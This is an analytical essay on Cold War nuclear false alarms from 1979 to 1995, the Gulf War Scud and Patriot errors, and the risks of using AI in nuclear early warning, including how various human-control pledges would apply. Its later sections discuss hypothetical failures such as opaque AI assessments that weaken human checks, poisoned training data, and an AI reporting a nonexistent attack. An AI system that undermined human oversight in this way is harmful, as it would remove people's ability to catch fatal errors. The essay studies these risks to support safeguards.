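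One of the four Threat Assessment Conferences took place at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, after a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call with four or five minutes left before the predicted impact. He wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

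### The simulated attack of November 1979

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation was software for testing NORAD's computers and had somehow crossed into the live system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

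The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that the display matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile bases, and appeared at all four command posts. The staff therefore could not dismiss it as a fault at one post or as an absurd way to start a war.

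Officers rejected the alarm of November 9, 1979, because the satellites and radars had not detected the attack shown on the display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a report attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies. The satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. A Threat Assessment Conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, by the Air Force's history office, gives eight minutes. Either figure leaves time to spare against a land-based missile, which takes about half an hour to arrive, but little or none against a missile from a nearby submarine, for which an older American radar network gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

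Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear unit had gone to a higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was trying to reassure Carter.

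Brown concluded that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point and wrote that American "complacency" about such alarms disturbed him.

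### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages used the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The first false numbers, on 28 May, lasted only six seconds. The alarm of 3 June lasted half an hour, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

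- **About 2:26 a.m., Washington time:** SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, and within seconds 200.
- **Less than 2 minutes later:** SAC orders its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.
- **After 6 minutes:** SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **After 12 minutes:** the Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed.
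- **After 32 minutes:** the Threat Assessment Conference ends.

Brown (1980) wrote in *False Missile Alerts* that the officers recognised the error within two or three minutes. Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that the officers disbelieved the alert because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles, because its data reached them by another route. But NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else, so its staff could say that no attack was under way but could not explain the numbers.

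Precautions continued after people had stopped believing the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer convened the Threat Assessment Conference after every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater accepted that he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off even though NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

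On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the duty officers' conference ended after about four minutes, but SAC stayed on alert for another thirteen minutes.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, concludes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He notes that the officers had sensor data showing no attack, yet gave weight to random numbers because their checklists required it. His criticism of the checklists is fair, but they governed only steps that commanders could reverse. SAC required its officers to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, so starting the engines did not mean that they believed the display. After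 June, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

According to one story, an alarm came much closer to reaching the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and the false count rose from hundreds to about two thousand. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski believed the warning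 for some minutes, but he had asked for confirmation before calling the president, and the check exposed the error.

### Petrov and the satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow where Soviet officers checked warnings from a new satellite system. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. "The siren howled, but I just sat there for a few seconds", he later told the BBC, as quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017).

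Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana were in line at that moment, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. This explanation is a reconstruction, but the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different view of the missile fields the following year, which would have guarded against this fault.

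Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He had often heard in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and the alarm showed five missiles. He also said that Soviet ground radars had shown no sign of an attack, according to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations. And he knew the system well. The site's *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning programs, which had gone into service before they were fully ready.

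The radars were a weaker check on the satellites than they might seem. Forden and colleagues write that the radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave perhaps 15 minutes' warning. The satellites were supposed to extend this to 30. So for roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. If Petrov decided in the first few minutes, he was relying on the small number of missiles reported and on his doubts about the system.

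His reasoning about numbers was sound for that alarm, but it would have failed in November 1979, when the false alarm showed an attack as large as a real one.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts credit him with doing so. According to RFE/RL, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, but in other accounts he told his superiors the alarm was false. The warning may have gone automatically to the General Staff, who seem to have called him for more information. Podvig later told Russia Matters that the standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching anything. If he is right, several people would have had to make further mistakes before the Soviet Union launched, and the absence of explosions would probably have stopped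 them.

Petrov still rejected a machine's warning at a tense time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. An investigation followed, in which he believed officials tried to blame him for the system's faults.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia detected it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar operators.

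Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts of what followed. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile. It flew like an American Trident. A submarine could have fired a Trident to set off a nuclear explosion high above Russia and blind its radars before a larger attack. Russian planners therefore did not consider an attack that began with a single missile absurd, although Petrov had thought an attack with only five was. The officers settled the question by tracking the rocket until, within minutes, they saw that it was flying away from Russia. None of the collected accounts mentions a second sensor.

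People disagree most about how far the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase", which links the president to his commanders, for the first time and had followed the rocket's flight with them. Sokov agrees that the alert reached the briefcase but says it reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, wrote that Yeltsin's officers were believed to have advised him to launch.

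Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin. He thinks it probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning forces, and finds it plausible that someone staged the briefcase scene the next day. People had reasons to exaggerate the incident, because the war in Chechnya had made Russia's army look weak and the officers who ran missile warning were trying to prevent another service from taking it over. Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten. If he is right, we can learn something about radar staff from the incident, but nothing about how a president responds to a false warning.

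### False Scud warnings in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, warning staff had to deal with false alarms while an enemy was firing real missiles. A later Department of Defense review found at least 60 false warnings of Iraqi Scud missiles in the Kuwait theatre. Most of these probably arose when people misread the first heat signals detected by satellites, since exploding bombs, flares or burning weapons stores could also produce such signals.

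Staff cancelled many of the warnings within minutes, and the number of false alarms fell after the first eight days. The review suggests that people may have become better at judging the signals or changed their procedures, but does not establish either.

Warnings went out before anyone was certain because troops needed time to put on protective clothing and take shelter. That was sensible, since a false alarm usually caused only discomfort. At one Army hospital, 250 people sat in the dark for two hours in chemical suits because returning American bombers had looked like Scuds on radar. There were also false reports confirming attacks. After a warning on 17 January, three days before Iraq's first missile attack on the theatre, reports described missile impacts and even the collection of Scud fragments.

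Patriot's mistakes were more serious because the system could fire. Between 18 and 23 January, it detected 20 false targets because its software misread signals from other American equipment that had entered the back of its radar. Soldiers had no part in the decision to fire at that stage. The batteries launched 22 or 24 missiles at nothing, and the Army credited one of these missiles with the first successful interception of a Scud.

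Patriot units then switched to manual mode. The Army also corrected the software and covered the backs of the radars. The review found that the units engaged no false targets after 23 January, but the repairs may explain that as much as the operators do.

### Why people refused to believe the alarms

| | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a second sensor | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Radars showed nothing, but could not yet have seen missiles at first | None reported |
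| Implausible attack | No | Yes: random, contradictory numbers | Yes: only five missiles | Partly: a single missile, but one with a possible purpose |
| Known unreliability | Yes: recent false radar alarms | Yes, especially on 6 June | Yes: Petrov knew the system was unfinished | Not reported |
| Expectation of war | Low, though relations were poor | Low, though relations were worse | Higher, but no fighting | Low |
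| Duty to fire | None | None | None | None for the radar staff |

During the American false alarms, officers had the best check, a second source of data that did not pass through the faulty equipment. Direct lines from the sensors mattered as much as the sensors themselves. If the Pentagon and SAC had received only NORAD's processed data, their officers would have had to call NORAD and trust the answer, and in November 1979 NORAD's own screens were wrong too.

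Familiarity with false alarms also helped, but it gave duty officers good reason to expect the next alarm to be harmless, since none of the 147 possible threats they examined in those 18 months was an attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. No real attack has ever tested whether they would, and the officers' perfect record doesn't settle the question, because an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have the same record.

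Finally, the people who judged the warnings did not have to fire anything. They could reject a warning or ask for more data without losing a chance to defend themselves. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the decision about whether an attack was happening separate from the decision about how to respond. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that American planning moved away from this separation in the late 1970s. He thought safeguards such as waiting to confirm an attack became weaker once war plans included launching missiles before the enemy's warheads landed.

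### What survivors can and cannot see

A sceptic can reply that we know only about the alarms people caught. If one had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. Four successes are also too few to show that the risk is small. Even if each alarm had a one-in-ten chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would have been about 66%.

But survivorship bias would keep only the worst failures out of the record. If warning staff usually deferred to their machines, the American records should contain false alarms that reached the president or made missile crews prepare to launch. Hart and Goldwater found that no alarm had ever led to a Missile Attack Conference. Only four of the 147 possible threats led even to a Threat Assessment Conference, and one of those four was a genuine Soviet test launch. This is evidence that people filtered out errors early, but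 it covers only 18 months in one country, and much less is public about Soviet alarms.

The sceptic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that none of the four alarms came during a shooting war with the apparent attacker. The National Security Archive reports that there were also false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. People handled those without disaster too, but the superpowers were not exchanging fire. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, because nervous officials might have launched the bombers.

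The other side could then have seen those bombers and mistaken the precaution for an attack. In June 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

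## What carries over from air defence to nuclear warning

Petrov rejected a computer's false warning in 1983, while Patriot operators twice believed theirs in 2003. Writers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear warning often put such cases together. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, an article on the website of the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, argues roughly as follows:

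1. In 1988 and 2003, automated systems misidentified aircraft, and the operators trusted them too much to challenge them.
2. In 1983, Petrov averted a catastrophe by questioning his system. Another officer might have believed it.
3. Armed forces are bringing AI into early warning and intelligence, and people who rely on algorithms every day may become less willing to question them.
4. It is therefore not enough to have a person "in the loop".

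*What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), written for the London think tank Chatham House, discusses the Patriot shootdowns but not the Vincennes. Messmer points out that Patriot shot down friendly aircraft even with people in the loop, and that the same kind of mistake with nuclear weapons would be far worse. She adds that modern AI could be harder to check because many systems use neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following written rules. An operator may therefore be unable to find out how the system reached its answer.

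In a January 2025 debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, warned that an AI warning system might perform well in peacetime and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. By then, operators would have come to trust it because of its good record and stopped checking it. His main example was self-driving cars, which drive well in some conditions and then crash without warning.

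### What the accidents can support

Kania's account of the accidents is the weakest part of her argument. She writes that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system, but the crew misidentified the plane themselves.

The Patriot cases fit better, because the software was wrong. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no way to discover the error, and according to Hawley, nobody meant to fire at the F/A-18. The Gettysburg shootdown, which happened six years after Kania's article, is a better example of misplaced trust in equipment.

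Petrov's case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody knows what another officer would have done. Officers at several command posts rejected the warnings in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, so those rejections did not depend on one unusually sceptical person.

However, Kania's conclusion doesn't depend on all of this. The Tornado shootdown alone shows that people can have the authority to refuse and still be unable to catch a machine's mistake. The analogy holds if warning staff or a president could end up in the same position.

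### The two settings compared

The table compares the air-defence cases with the American nuclear warning system, the best documented such system. The false-alarm rate for missile warning comes from Space Systems Command, the part of the US Space Force that develops and buys its equipment.

| | Air defence | Nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About a minute for the Tornado; under four minutes for the captain of the Vincennes | At most half an hour from launch to impact, and only a few minutes if a submarine fires from nearby |
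| Independent sensors | Usually one unit's radar, plus IFF | Satellites that detect heat and radars that track missiles |
| Levels of review | The crew, and sometimes a commander who relies on its report | Several command posts, then senior commanders, then the president |
| Authority to fire | The captain or battery crew, in self-defence | The president; warning staff have none |
| False alarms | Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 | About 1,200 for every real missile event; no warning of a nuclear attack has ever been true |
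| Cost of waiting | Possible loss of the ship, the battery or the troops it protects | Possible loss of land-based missiles, bombers and command posts, but not of submarines at sea |
| Cost of error | 290 dead in 1988, three in 2003 | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Practice on real events | Aircraft fly past every day; enemy missiles are rare outside a war | Real launches every month, but never a nuclear attack |

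Patriot's false-alarm figure covers only the tracks it fired at, while the Space Force's covers every detection that might be a missile, more than 6,500 a month. At the Space Force's false-alarm rate, only about five of those a month are real, presumably tests, space launches and conventional missiles. Warning staff therefore have good reason to expect a new signal to be harmless, much more than a Patriot crew had when it saw a missile symbol on its screen.

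### Similarities

In both air defence and nuclear warning, people may have only minutes to decide, and nuclear warning staff use some of that time before anyone calls the president. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders might have days or weeks in other situations. The comparison with air defence is closest when a state plans to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land.

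An assessment can also lose its uncertainty as people pass it upwards. On the Vincennes, reports of a "possible F-14" became reports of an F-14 within about a minute. Shanahan fears that AI will give leaders similar false confidence in the information they receive, and they may not know that AI helped to produce it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that algorithms often output a confidence level. That could preserve the doubt if every officer in the chain passes it on. But nobody can test such confidence levels against real nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none.

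A president could not inspect the raw satellite data and would have to rely on other people's summaries, as Admiral Less, on a pier in Bahrain, did with the Vincennes's tracks.

Leaders in both settings may also fear losing the means to respond, like Captain Rogers as the aircraft approached. A president might have to choose between launching land-based missiles and risking their destruction in their silos.

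### Differences

A Patriot crew could fire in self-defence. A duty officer at a warning centre may be in danger too, but can only report the threat or start precautions that commanders can reverse.

Several command posts also review each warning. In 1980, the American posts could check the alarm against data directly from the sensors, unlike the Patriot units that agreed about the F/A-18.

AI could weaken this protection even if every command post stayed open. If one program combined all the sensor data and staff at every post saw only its conclusions, they would agree whether or not the program was right. Kania recommends building in several ways to check an AI system's picture against reality, which would address this danger.

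### Forces that survive a first strike

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, thinks that the security of a state's second-strike forces matters more than the technology. These are weapons, such as missiles on submarines at sea, that could survive a nuclear attack and hit back. A government that trusts them has little reason to accept unreliable automation in exchange for speed, but one that fears a first strike could destroy its weapons or kill its leaders has more reason to automate. Horowitz expects North Korea, or even Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. He presents this as a prediction from theory, since there is hardly any evidence yet of how states will use AI in nuclear systems.

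A simple calculation shows why secure forces matter. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *E* the harm from firing at a false alarm, and *W* the extra harm from holding fire if the attack is real. Firing does less expected harm than waiting only if

*p* > *E* ÷ (*E* + *W*)

If firing by mistake would do as much harm as waiting, as a captain might judge when weighing his ship against an airliner, the threshold is 50%. If a mistaken nuclear launch would do 100 times as much harm as waiting, the threshold is 99%. Submarines that can retaliate later reduce the harm of waiting, *W*, and so raise the threshold. Participants in Tao's experiment tended to launch at about 61%, which makes sense only if a mistaken launch is about one and a half times as harmful as waiting.

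Secure nuclear forces make it possible for leaders to wait. This is the biggest difference from air defence, where a battery that waits too long may not get a second chance. But leaders with secure forces may still adopt plans that rush their decision. The United States already had missile submarines in the late 1970s, when, according to Blair, its planning moved towards launching before enemy warheads landed.

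AI could also make retaliatory forces less secure by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Shanahan considers this especially destabilising. Horowitz doubts that tracking them will be easy, because mobile launchers can move before a strike arrives and underwater drones have limited power and communications. If Shanahan is right, an enemy's use of AI to track these forces could put more pressure on a president than the use of AI in the warning system.

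### What is known about AI in early warning

American early warning is semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting them, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The clearest public example of AI in this work is software from the defence company Northrop Grumman that identifies false missile tracks from features such as speed, shape and altitude.

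A Northrop director told C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so analysts need help sorting them. Aviation Week's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives that figure for one group of warning satellites and says the software was due to enter operational use in 2025. In November 2026, Agahi still said the software could help if it succeeded, so it is unclear whether the military relies on it.

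The filter removes false missiles from the screen, which is almost the opposite of what Patriot's software did in 2003. Its most dangerous error would therefore be to hide a real missile. Northrop says it designed the filter to prevent this.

Even if a filter cut false alarms by 80% across all sensors, about 240 would remain for every real event. These would probably be the ones that look most like missiles, and analysts would have less practice at rejecting false alarms. The filter might therefore make each remaining alarm more convincing, although nobody appears to have tested this.

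Other uses are less clear:

- **Combining data.** The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would bring together satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss, Agahi reports.
- **Cybersecurity.** Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report progress in using AI to protect nuclear communications. They also write that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI.
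- **Analysis for nuclear commanders.** The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to its mission. He mentioned interpreting large streams of data, but the quotation does not specify whether these include missile warnings.

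Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear systems. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought indirect use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as already under way, without adequate safeguards. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a nuclear system. For example, a program that protects a communications network can be part of nuclear command without deciding whether an attack is real.

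The worst outcomes are still hypothetical. Horowitz worries that governments might trust AI enough to employ fewer watch officers or none, leaving no one to doubt the next false alarm as Petrov did. Others fear that an enemy could corrupt the training data, or that a system might report a nonexistent attack during a crisis. Publicly known projects make some of these failures easier to imagine, but they do not show that any state relies on AI to judge whether it is under nuclear attack.

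### Whether AI would give leaders more time

The main argument for using AI in warning is that it could give people longer to think. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre in 2025, argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one minute less to decide what to do. Messmer agrees that AI could reduce the danger in this way, despite her warning about Patriot.

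Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the extra time from AI an illusion. Even a very accurate system may make a rare error, and with nuclear weapons one error could be catastrophic, so people would have to check each warning. If they also had to understand how an opaque system reached its answer, checking could take more time than the AI had saved.

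The objection is strong if staff can check the AI only by examining its reasoning. But the officers in June 1980 rejected the alarm without knowing why the display was wrong, because they could compare it with the sensors. AI could save time if it found possible launches sooner and staff then checked them against data it had not processed. However, a second sensor may not provide that data in time, as with the Soviet radars in 1983.

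Scharre's objection that there is no training data for nuclear war also applies more to recognising or predicting a nuclear attack than to detecting a missile launch. A system can learn what a launch looks like because real launches happen every month, and Northrop trained its filter on real data. Nobody has data on what a large nuclear attack looks like to modern sensors, or on how a government behaves just before it starts one. Agahi similarly separates detecting a launch, which AI may do well, from deciding whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context.

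### What the pledges cover

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This statement is narrower than the agreement Messmer describes, to keep AI out of launch decisions, because a president could follow an AI system's advice and still control the decision. It is also not legally binding.

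Some earlier commitments went further. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. France, the United Kingdom and the United States used similar words in a joint paper that year, although Shanahan notes that the paper did not mention AI. He adds that the US State Department put this wording into a draft declaration on military AI. The final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

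The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, has no legal force but demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover the assessment? |
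|---|---|---|
| US policy review, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision | Yes |
| France, UK and US paper, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" national decisions | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Probably, though it does not name early warning |

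No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a January 2026 commentary by RSIS, a think tank and graduate school in Singapore. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

None of the reasons RSIS reports is an objection to human control itself. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out AI's possible benefits, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and ignored differences between countries' systems. RSIS suspects the nuclear states also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour.

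The disagreement continued into late 2026. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. They listed early warning among the systems where AI could raise the risks. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report. Scharre and Depp still call the statement by Biden and Xi a valuable first step, and Messmer wants every nuclear state to make a similar commitment.

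### The pledges applied to 1988 and 2003

If American forces had promised in 1988 to keep human control over the decision to fire, the crew of the Vincennes would have kept that promise and still destroyed the airliner, because Captain Rogers turned the key himself. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would also have kept it, if the British account is right that they launched the missile.

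The F/A-18 case is less clear. If the command centre meant to fire, the launch was consistent with the promise. If Hawley is right, an officer wanted only to make the launchers ready and the system fired, which would have broken the promise. In that case, a rule requiring a person to consent to each launch might have saved Lieutenant White. The wording that Biden and Xi used would therefore have prevented at most one of the three shootdowns.

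The broader promise of human control, which also covers actions that inform a decision, would not have prevented the shootdown either. The Vincennes crew took part in the assessment and introduced the errors. An automatic alert that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than another person repeating what the crew believed.

In the Tornado case, whether the Patriot battery would have kept a promise of human "involvement" depends on what the word means. The Army could have argued that it kept the promise because people had chosen the software's criteria, watched the screen and sent an IFF query. The battery would have broken the promise if "involvement" required that someone be able to test the classification against independent evidence, and only that stricter requirement might have saved the Tornado.

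A president can therefore control the launch decision without controlling the assessment behind it. Shanahan thinks automated launch is the easier danger to ban, while AI's hidden influence on intelligence is harder to detect. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Amoroso and his colleagues want international law or military manuals to extend human control to systems that only give advice. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards.

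A narrow pledge still has some value. As Horowitz notes, an agreement to keep a person in the loop would rule out a "dead hand", a system that launches by itself after an attack. But a government could replace all its watch officers with software and still honour the statement by Biden and Xi, as long as the president gave the order. The American warning system of June 1980 would have complied even without the direct lines to the sensors that let officers see the alarm was false.
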